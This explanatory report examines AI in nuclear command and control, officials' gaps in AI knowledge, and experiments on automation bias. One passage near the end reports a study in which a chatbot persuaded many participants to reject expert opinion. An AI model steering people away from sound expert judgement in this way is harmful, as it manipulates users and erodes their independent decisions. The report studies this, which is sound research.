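# Teaching governments, military leaders and the public about AI in nuclear decision-making

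## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters them

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The people, procedures and equipment for this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them date from the Cold War. The United States is rebuilding them at a time when artificial intelligence (AI) can sort images, merge sensor readings and draft plans.

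Many of the people who would rely on AI software in nuclear decisions, write rules for it or vote on it know little about how it works. A president, a radar operator and a senator would each encounter it at a different point, so they need to know different things about it.

### From a sensor to a launch order

The American process is the best documented. It starts when infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile. Ground radars track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. Computers compare these signals with preset thresholds and automatically raise an alert when a heat source is large enough or a track looks ballistic.

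Under a US rule called dual phenomenology, two independent systems that work on different physical principles must both detect the threat. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar echo, and space debris that shows up on radar has no hot plume. Saltini and colleagues place this check before the alert goes out, but Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, allows that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the President, in which case the second confirmation would arrive after the process had started. The rule cannot catch errors that arise after the sensors. In 1979, for example, a training tape at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, set off a false warning that led to a first emergency conference but went no further.

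In the next stage, assessment, software calculates where each missile is heading and when it would land, and analysts check that output against other intelligence and decide whether to believe it. If the threat looks serious, the military convenes a series of conferences over secure lines. The first reviews the warning data, a missile attack conference works on the response, and the last oversees the sending of any order. The President takes part along with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Hays writes that they follow a script so that nobody skips a verification step.

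Most of the options are ready in advance. A military aide stays near the President with a briefcase, the "football", that reportedly holds a book of war plans. Given enough time, the President can ask STRATCOM to draw up other options. The decision belongs to the President alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the generals nor Congress can overrule it, and doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to discussion and changes than to a refusal.

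To give the order, the President identifies himself with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Staff turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by radio, by satellite and from aircraft whose long trailing antennas can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together before anything launches. Bombers can still turn back after launch, but missiles cannot.

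Other states handle launch authority differently. In India and Pakistan, a body under the prime minister holds it. Britain's prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communications fail.

### Minutes in one case, weeks in another

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the President wants to fire back before the warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning, every step from detecting the attack to transmitting the launch order has to fit into that time. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think this leaves the President less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

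Nuclear decisions do not always have to be made quickly. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early, so the President may choose to wait. A nuclear war might also grow out of a conventional one, or the United States might use nuclear weapons first. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, points out in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may sometimes have days or weeks to decide.

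In the short case, AI is attractive because it could save time. Hays argues that software that made the warning clearer could leave room for a longer conference with more people. One panellist at a February 2026 Washington roundtable, written up in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), saw danger in the same speed because delay gives diplomats a chance to talk, and a faster process may take that chance away. In a slow crisis, time is rarely short. The intelligence reports, forecasts and draft plans that build up over days matter more, and staff may have used AI to produce any of them.

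### Rules, learned patterns and language models

People use the word AI for several different kinds of software. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, an executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. The new term has added to the confusion because it refers to the same technology.

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat signature passes a set value. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile warning works this way today, with human operators validating the result. Nuclear planners have long preferred systems they can predict and check.

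In machine learning, engineers don't write the program's rules themselves. They give it many examples, often with the right answers attached, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit. The resulting program can recognise patterns that no one could spell out, but it is hard to inspect and may go wrong on a case unlike its examples. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for a first pass over satellite images, which now arrive in greater numbers than people could look through. NORAD's Pathfinder tool merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a filter that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is really a missile.

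A large language model is also a product of machine learning. It is trained on text and produces answers, summaries and plans in ordinary language, which are sometimes fluent but wrong. The public examples come from work close to the nuclear decision chain but outside it. In November 2025, US Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to try out AI tools, including a language model, on its campaign order for 2026. Staff fed in doctrine and manuals and checked the output, a process one organiser described as "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). Shanahan considers language models a more immediate risk than they seem, because an analyst's summary can enter a nuclear assessment without a label showing that AI helped write it.

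### Eight areas of use

Participants in the February roundtable sorted the possible uses of AI into eight areas. Some of the software already used in these areas is plain automation that is much older than the current excitement about AI.

| Area | What AI could do | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions, ageing and safety of warheads | On trial: OpenAI arranged in 2025 for cleared staff at US weapons laboratories to test its models | Saltini and colleagues |
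| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data, including early warning | In use: rule-based warning, machine-sorted images. In development: filters for false missile tracks | Mishra and Reiner; Agahi |
| Decision-making | Support the conference, advise the leader | In use: command-centre software that presents options. Under discussion: an AI adviser | Saltini and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists |
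| Planning | Draft and check war plans and target lists | In use: image sorting that feeds target lists. Under discussion: new strike options written during a crisis | Federation of American Scientists |
| Communications | Route messages around damage or jamming | In development: programs that defend military networks by themselves | Hays |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Spot faults, predict failures | In use in supporting roles | Mishra and Reiner |
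| Force management | Run logistics, training and readiness | In use: automatic readiness reports. Under discussion: AI agents for routine upkeep | Saltini and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists |
| Force direction | Carry out the order; at the extreme, launch without a person | In use: software that composes the launch message after a person decides. Automated launch: rejected by the United States and China | Saltini and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists |

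Participants put research at the safer end and thought that support for the decision itself could carry extreme risk. In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes how gradual the move towards decision support could be. American presidents have a paper binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, called the Black Book. The first step could be to put the same pages on a tablet. Later steps could add three-dimensional displays, links to databases, software that guesses what the President wants to know but has not managed to ask, and finally recommendations with arguments for and against. Long writes that each step is potentially reasonable but probably adds risk.

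He is less worried about early warning, where he expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with that of the current semi-automated process. Agahi distinguishes between detecting a launch and interpreting it. Software may be good at detection but still lack the political and military context that a person would use to tell a test from an attack.

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before a system's output has effect. STRATCOM's commander promised in 2025 to keep one "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", and China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The promise is clearest at the end of the chain, where the alternative is a machine that launches weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came close to that with Perimetr. Once someone had activated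 it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Earlier in the chain the promise guarantees less, because a person can be in the loop and still see only what the software has selected.

### Where integration stood in late 2026

Specialists disagree about whether AI is already in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it there directly. Six months later the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already in parts of the system. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based warning software, which has been in use for decades. More recent machine learning is found mostly early in the decision chain, where it sorts images and merges sensor data. Secrecy makes the rest of the disagreement hard to settle, and Saltini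 and colleagues had to infer a good deal from official hints and contractors' descriptions.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told the defence website War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. Adm. Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander, gave AI more prominence that August. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that he named AI integration among the tasks of a sweeping modernisation.

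The most specific public plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The unit wants AI that merges satellite, radar, video and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts must carry confidence scores and suit "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human on the loop watches and may step in, but the system does not wait for them. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) placed the project in conventional missile defence, where operators must ration scarce interceptors. Agahi treats it as a possible improvement to nuclear early warning. It could well be both, because most NC3 systems also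 serve conventional forces.

That overlap makes the back-seat view less reassuring. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy launch and disabling the missiles before it happens. Much of that work falls under intelligence and conventional operations, where Scharre and Depp see the Pentagon focusing its attention. AI could therefore shape a nuclear crisis even if no one had put it into NC3.

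### Whose knowledge matters

A head of government decides whether to use nuclear weapons and, just as importantly, whether to wait. Commanders and advisers decide which options to present and how much confidence to express in a warning. Warning crews judge whether a sensor reading shows a real attack, and missile crews judge whether a message they receive is genuine. Diplomats negotiate what states promise each other about human control and how those promises define their terms.

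Legislators fund the systems and can set limits on them. The US defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a strike requires positive human action. Voters choose the legislators and, in some countries, the one person who can order a nuclear strike. Engineers choose the software's training examples, set its thresholds and design the screen a commander will see. Participants told the Federation of American Scientists that AI developers often know little about nuclear operations or decisions in a crisis.

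AI literacy means knowing enough about how an AI system works, and how it fails, to judge when to rely on its output. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when the evidence favours using it. Calibrated reliance is relying on a machine's output as much as its reliability warrants. Shanahan expects automation bias to be a particular danger in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and everyone is under stress. Algorithm aversion carries risks too, because an officer who dismisses software that has correctly marked a warning as false may pass the false warning on.

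## Why officials and officers often lack technical understanding of AI

Pranay Vaddi, the former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, admits in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that he can't keep up with Chris McGuire on what AI can and can't do for nuclear policy. McGuire, who also speaks on the podcast, moved from nuclear arms control to technology policy. Vaddi thinks many people in his field who now work on AI are in the same position as him. This gap comes more from how governments acquire technology, guard information and manage careers than from a lack of ability.

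### Builders outside government

The US government led the research that produced nuclear weapons and has kept tight control of the results. An official with the right clearance could ask someone in government how a warhead worked. But AI comes mostly from private firms working for commercial customers. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

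People in Washington often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, as a model for AI. Several participants in the February 2026 roundtable told the Federation of American Scientists that the comparison hides the most important fact about AI today: the government is not its main builder. An official who takes the comparison seriously may assume that somebody in government has inside knowledge of the newest models, when the person with that knowledge may well work for the supplier.

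### Secrecy on both sides

Engineers at AI companies understand the technology but know less about NC3. Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that most information about NC3 is classified and each nuclear state arranges its system differently, so outsiders can form only an approximate picture. A developer who has never seen the script for a missile attack conference can't easily tell how the people on the call will interpret a confidence score of 70 per cent, or what they will do in the next minute.

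Even specialists differ in what they know about AI and nuclear systems. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, held a workshop on AI and nuclear stability. Some participants worked directly with US nuclear systems and others studied decision-making algorithms. According to IST's *Q&A* (2025), they first needed a common understanding of what nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is and which of its systems already contained AI or could have it added.

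Officials can't see how AI models work internally. Companies keep many details private, but full access would not solve the problem. A large language model can contain billions or trillions of internal numbers, and Saltini explains that, apart from some limited aspects, nobody can follow how it gets from its input to its output. Simpler models are easier to inspect but tend to perform worse. Engineers can tell officials how often a model has failed in tests, but they can't fully explain how it produced its outputs.

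Secrecy also limits what one part of government can learn from another. To find examples of AI purchases at the Pentagon, GAO's auditors had to work from a classified list of more than 200 activities, which a legislative aide without clearance could not read.

### The "translation problem"

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk and paid for the event. More than 60 people attended from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. Participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often don't know enough about what current models can and can't do to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't know enough about nuclear operations, command arrangements or crisis decisions to anticipate how their systems might behave in those settings. Several speakers called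 this a translation problem between communities that do not yet share language, assumptions or incentives.

A ministry may require warning software to be "highly reliable" without realising that it must also specify what data to test it on, what to compare it with, and whether a missed launch counts as worse than a false alarm. If those choices are left to an engineer, the software may be tested on thousands of ordinary days but never on the confused conditions of a crisis, when its reliability would matter.

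The finding is based on what participants said about themselves and each other. Nobody tested their knowledge. People who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably already believe the problem is serious. Still, the complaint came from a mixed group and fits what Vaddi says about his own field.

### Short postings and fast models

Diplomats and military officers are mostly generalists, and their employers move them to new posts every few years. Crocker (2026), in *Transforming Diplomatic Productivity with AI*, writes that American diplomats change posts as often as every two years. Their knowledge typically leaves with them, and their replacements start again. Crocker is writing about how embassies are run, but technical knowledge of AI can be lost in the same way, as when a diplomat who has spent a year learning how machine learning fails moves to a trade desk. Crocker proposes using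 AI to pass knowledge on, but the next diplomat would then have to judge the reliability of that system too.

A good personnel system could soften the effect by sending people with AI skills to the posts that need them, but the Pentagon did not have one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. The department had written descriptions of the relevant jobs but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel databases.

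AI also changes quickly. The Stanford researchers whom GAO cites estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which is a nearly thirtyfold increase over a two-year posting. Computing power is not the same as ability, and basic lessons about how machine learning fails may stay useful for years, but lists of what AI cannot do go out of date much sooner. If a staff college takes a year to write and approve a course, its first students may learn about models that their own offices have already replaced.

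### Learning from the seller

Companies that sell AI have a good reason to explain it to officials, and they may do so before anyone else does. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that in some cases companies had introduced their products to agencies that had no specific AI requirement. An agency usually decides what it needs before it compares offers. If the offer comes first, the company's demonstration can shape what the agency thinks it needs, and the agency has no standard of its own for judging the product.

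Sales material may also overstate what a product can do. At an earlier workshop, written up in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants with government experience described military technology start-ups that had high market valuations but little product to show.

Lessons from past purchases could correct this, but GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected them. Officials said their policies didn't require it. A contracting officer may never hear that a colleague elsewhere learned to insist on a particular test. Some buyers do check for themselves. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* mentions that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, ran reliability tests on several AI products before it awarded multi-year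 contracts. There are no public figures on how much of officials' knowledge of AI comes from vendors, so the importance of this cause is largely a guess.

### More urgent nuclear business

Vaddi recalls that nuclear specialists' general reaction to AI was "we have a lot of other problems". He lists deciding how many weapons the United States needed, modernisation programmes that were late and over budget, and pressure from China and Russia on America's allies. Most of his colleagues could not see why AI would change any of this.

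McGuire has a similar memory from the White House in mid-2021, when he proposed a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department staff found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do that. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, included a promise to keep a human in the loop, but McGuire told ChinaTalk that it went in "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". STRATCOM's commander was still repeating the promise's wording in 2025.

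These are the recollections of two men, one of whom was promoting the idea. If they are right, the main American commitment on AI and nuclear weapons passed with little argument about what it would require. McGuire says everyone now thinks about the risk daily. But there was still little guidance in February 2025, when participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US method for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3.

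### What goes wrong with "no AI in NC3"

Jon Wolfsthal, a former director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks the debate suffers because "nobody really knows what AI is", as quoted in PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*. For example, the National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the use of AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons be restricted, but McGuire, who worked with the commission, complains that people garble this into the slogan "no AI in NC3".

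Taken literally, the slogan would forbid not only a language model that recommends a strike, but also the rule-based software that has helped with missile warning since the Cold War and a program that predicts when a radar part will wear out. A general who knows that missile warning depends on automation will dismiss the ban as absurd. He may then also dismiss the narrower restriction, which he might have accepted on its own.

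Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that an AI adviser would be nothing new because AI has been in early warning for decades without causing a war. That record comes largely from software whose rules engineers wrote and could check. Saltini wants to distinguish firmly between rule-based systems, basic machine learning and deep learning (the many-layered technique behind language models) because their risks are so different. McGuire's own reply to the slogan, that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", also blurs these distinctions. He means warning and detection, and he wants the decision to stay with the president, but the phrase could cover both a filter for false missile tracks and a program that ranks targets.

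Participants in the 2026 roundtable recommended asking narrower questions that name the system, the nuclear function it would affect, the human control that remains and the tests that are possible. Such questions can help people who disagree to discuss the same thing. For example, may a language model summarise warning data for a missile attack conference if an officer first compares the summary with the sensor readings?

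### How well anyone has measured the gap

Most evidence about officials' knowledge is indirect. At the 2025 workshop, some participants thought national leaders, who tend to be older, would be less likely to trust AI. Others replied that leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do. The Federation of American Scientists reports no data showing which view is right.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Congress used the defence act for 2022 to direct the Pentagon to assess gaps in the AI skills of its civilian and military staff. Two years later, a GAO audit found that the department could not identify its AI workforce. In September 2025 all three of GAO's recommendations were still open, although the Pentagon had partly met one of them. It expected to finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027. An audit of this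 kind examines job codes and plans. It shows that the Pentagon does not know how many of its people have AI skills, not that few of them do.

A later GAO audit, published in October 2026, gives more direct evidence of what individual officials know. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage such monitoring. Officials also said that better access to expertise would help them. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so officials may not have known because nobody had decided yet.

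Direct tests are rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, answered two multiple-choice questions about AI. Only 33 (14 per cent) got both right, compared with 25 people in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison favours the cadets, because the adults were of all ages and levels of education and answered before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets averaged 0.53 on a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, while the 702 adults in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university averaged 0.27.

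The quiz is a narrow measure. For the question on types of AI, the expected answer is three ways of training a machine-learning program. A cadet could memorise these without knowing when a missile-warning filter is likely to fail. Neither question mentions language models. The cadets, who volunteered from a compulsory course, were not yet officers and had no nuclear duties.

Asking people how much they know is easier than testing them. *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2026) surveyed 39 diplomats about their views of AI, the barriers to using it and the training they needed. A teacher can use such answers to find out what people want, but they are poor evidence of what people know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared self-rated with tested AI literacy. People who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than those who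 didn't. The combined correlation was 0.055, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.156.

The tests were evidently measuring something that the self-ratings missed. Verí reports that scores on one of them, a 51-question test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings. All three studies came from one research programme and used German-speaking adults, and the largest contains an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. Officers and officials may judge their own knowledge more accurately, though there is no obvious reason to expect it. A ministry that wants to know what its staff understand would have to test them, but even the newer tests lag behind the technology. Verí found none that fully covers the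 skills needed to supervise an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

### Advisers and tested equipment

One could reply that leaders don't need this knowledge. A president doesn't have to understand the physics of an infrared satellite, because engineers test it and advisers explain what it has detected. The human-in-the-loop promise of 2022 supports this view, since the officials who approved it didn't have to be experts in machine learning so long as someone like McGuire suggested it. Kahn and colleagues also found that people's background in AI did not predict whether they would follow a machine's wrong advice.

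Advisers on AI are scarce. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon division responsible for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished.

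Testing gives less assurance about an AI model than about a satellite. Participants in the 2026 roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly bad at others and sensitive to context, which makes them hard to certify for general use. They wanted evaluators to test the people and the software together. On that view, safety depends partly on how well users understand the software, so good software can't replace that understanding. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members will decide when to deploy AI systems and need to recognise when it would be wrong to leave a decision to a machine.

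How much technical understanding of AI people need depends on their role. A head of government has a large staff and may never use the software, so a little knowledge may be enough, mainly for choosing between advisers who disagree. A warning officer who sees an alert may have to judge it before they can reach an adviser.

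## How knowledge of AI changes the way people use its advice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software tracks objects in the sky and helps the crew tell friends from enemies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in this software. The operators usually favoured the automatic settings, which helped turn the error into a launch.

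In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

More suspicion of software might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew already disbelieved the system. Training therefore has to help people tell good advice from bad, not just raise or lower their trust.

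People sometimes need to learn not to override a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots' flight manual instructions are to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely. The Navy can compare pilots with the computer over many launches, but nobody can make a similar comparison for software that warns of a nuclear missile attack, because no such attack has ever happened.

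### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia, they surveyed only people living in cities.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using a short guide to its features. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In about nine-tenths of these rounds, a "team member" offered an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser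 was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. In the remaining rounds, no advice came and the first answer stood.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions counted for a fifth of the score, how much the person had heard or read about AI for two fifths, and experience of programming or using AI applications for the other two fifths. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from an AI.

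| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve. They reasoned that people who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it, while people who know a little feel they understand it but can't yet see its limits, so they rely on it too much. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their competence. People who know a lot have learned what AI does well and where it fails, so their reliance should level off at about the right amount.

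The data support the shape of the curve better than this explanation of it. The curve counts people who corrected an error together with people who gave up a right answer on bad advice. The rates at its two ends are also closer than they look. The 16 per cent for the combined score seems to belong to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the published coefficients give between 19 and 20 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Horowitz and Kahn interpret nearly the same rate as aversion among people with no background and as good judgement among those with the highest scores.

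Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. When people in this group changed their answers, the share of changes that were for the better rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. People also switched more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but information about an algorithm's testing made little difference to those who distrusted AI. An officer who distrusts AI may therefore ignore a test report whether it is good or bad.

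If the curve describes what happens to one person over time, a short course could make over-reliance worse. An officer who arrived knowing nothing about AI and distrusting its advice could leave knowing just enough to defer to it. That may not take much knowledge, since switching in the raw data peaked near the average score, roughly what an ordinary adult knew about AI in 2022.

But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time, and none of them took a course. People with more background in AI may differ from others in many ways that the survey did not measure. Some kinds of learning may also carry more risk than others, since switching rose by ten percentage points with familiarity but by only three with quiz knowledge. A briefing that makes officers comfortable with AI without giving them practice at catching its errors could be one of the riskier kinds.

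### West Point cadets and the public

The cadet survey of May 2025 used the same aircraft task, and Kahn and colleagues again compared the 236 cadets with the 702 young, university-educated people from the nine-country survey. In the paper's results section, the cadets changed their answer after advice in 6.5 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 11.6 per cent. The summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation of the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 40 per cent less often.

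The researchers tested whether the cadets were also right more often by looking at the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the answer against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these rates include the many rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

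Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

That second finding is less certain than it appears. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds and AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. If so, the true rate of refusal is unknown. The researchers also warn that a person who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it.

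The cadets' best result may be their response to information about testing. They switched after 8.5 per cent of opinions from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent of opinions from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm hardly mattered to them. Neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was a person or an algorithm made a significant difference for the comparison group.

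The comparison can't show that training caused all this, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented it that way, because nobody assigned young people at random to West Point or to civilian life. The academy selects its students, and about 45 per cent of those invited chose to take part, for a small bonus in their course marks. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52 per cent. The public sample also came from nine countries and answered three years earlier.

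The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI, as the survey measured it, does not explain their advantage. Their military training might explain it, but so might selection, motivation or the date of the survey. The researchers say they cannot prove the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and added that the cadets' training was probably not typical of today's military.

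The aircraft task also differs greatly from a nuclear warning. The cadets faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and each aircraft could plausibly have been either friendly or hostile, whereas a warning officer may serve for an entire career without seeing a real attack. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, a kind of automation bias that matters a great deal in early warning. Participants always gave their own answer before they heard from the adviser, so they could not make this error.

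### What people believe about their own judgement

Surveys of trust could show how officers feel about AI before they use it. Kahn and colleagues cite two studies by Paul Lushenko, one of American cadets, written with Robert Sparrow, and one of trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues report that the studies found trust in AI in theory, together with a "conservative understanding" of how the military should use and oversee it.

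The West Point cadets had similarly mixed views. Far more of them agreed than disagreed that AI has many beneficial uses, but slightly more disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people. In the comparison group, those who thought AI more accurate clearly outnumbered those who did not. Trust in AI did not predict who followed bad advice in the aircraft task, so a command that surveys its officers' attitudes to AI will learn little about how they will use it.

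People may also misjudge how well they do with AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. On average, participants answered 13 questions correctly but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who worked without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. Most participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and taking the answer.

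People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21, which the researchers call small. They scored no better than the rest. The paper later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Robin Welsch, a co-author, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

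The finding relies on participants' ratings of their own understanding of AI, and Verí's comparison showed that self-ratings have little to do with tested knowledge. People who are generally sure of themselves may have claimed both more knowledge of AI and more correct answers. AI was also not the source of the overconfidence. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered money for accurate estimates, and participants working with AI and those working without it both still overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

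*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a related pattern in an experiment where a chatbot argued against expert opinion. Between 38 and 44 per cent of participants approved the experts' position before the conversation and rejected it afterwards. People with higher AI literacy were somewhat more likely to side with the chatbot. That correlation was also small (0.176 on a standardised scale), and the participants had received no training. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that AI-literate users will be sceptical. A president's adviser who feels at ease with AI might be more likely than a colleague to prefer an AI's fluent summary to an expert's warning.

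### Trials of training

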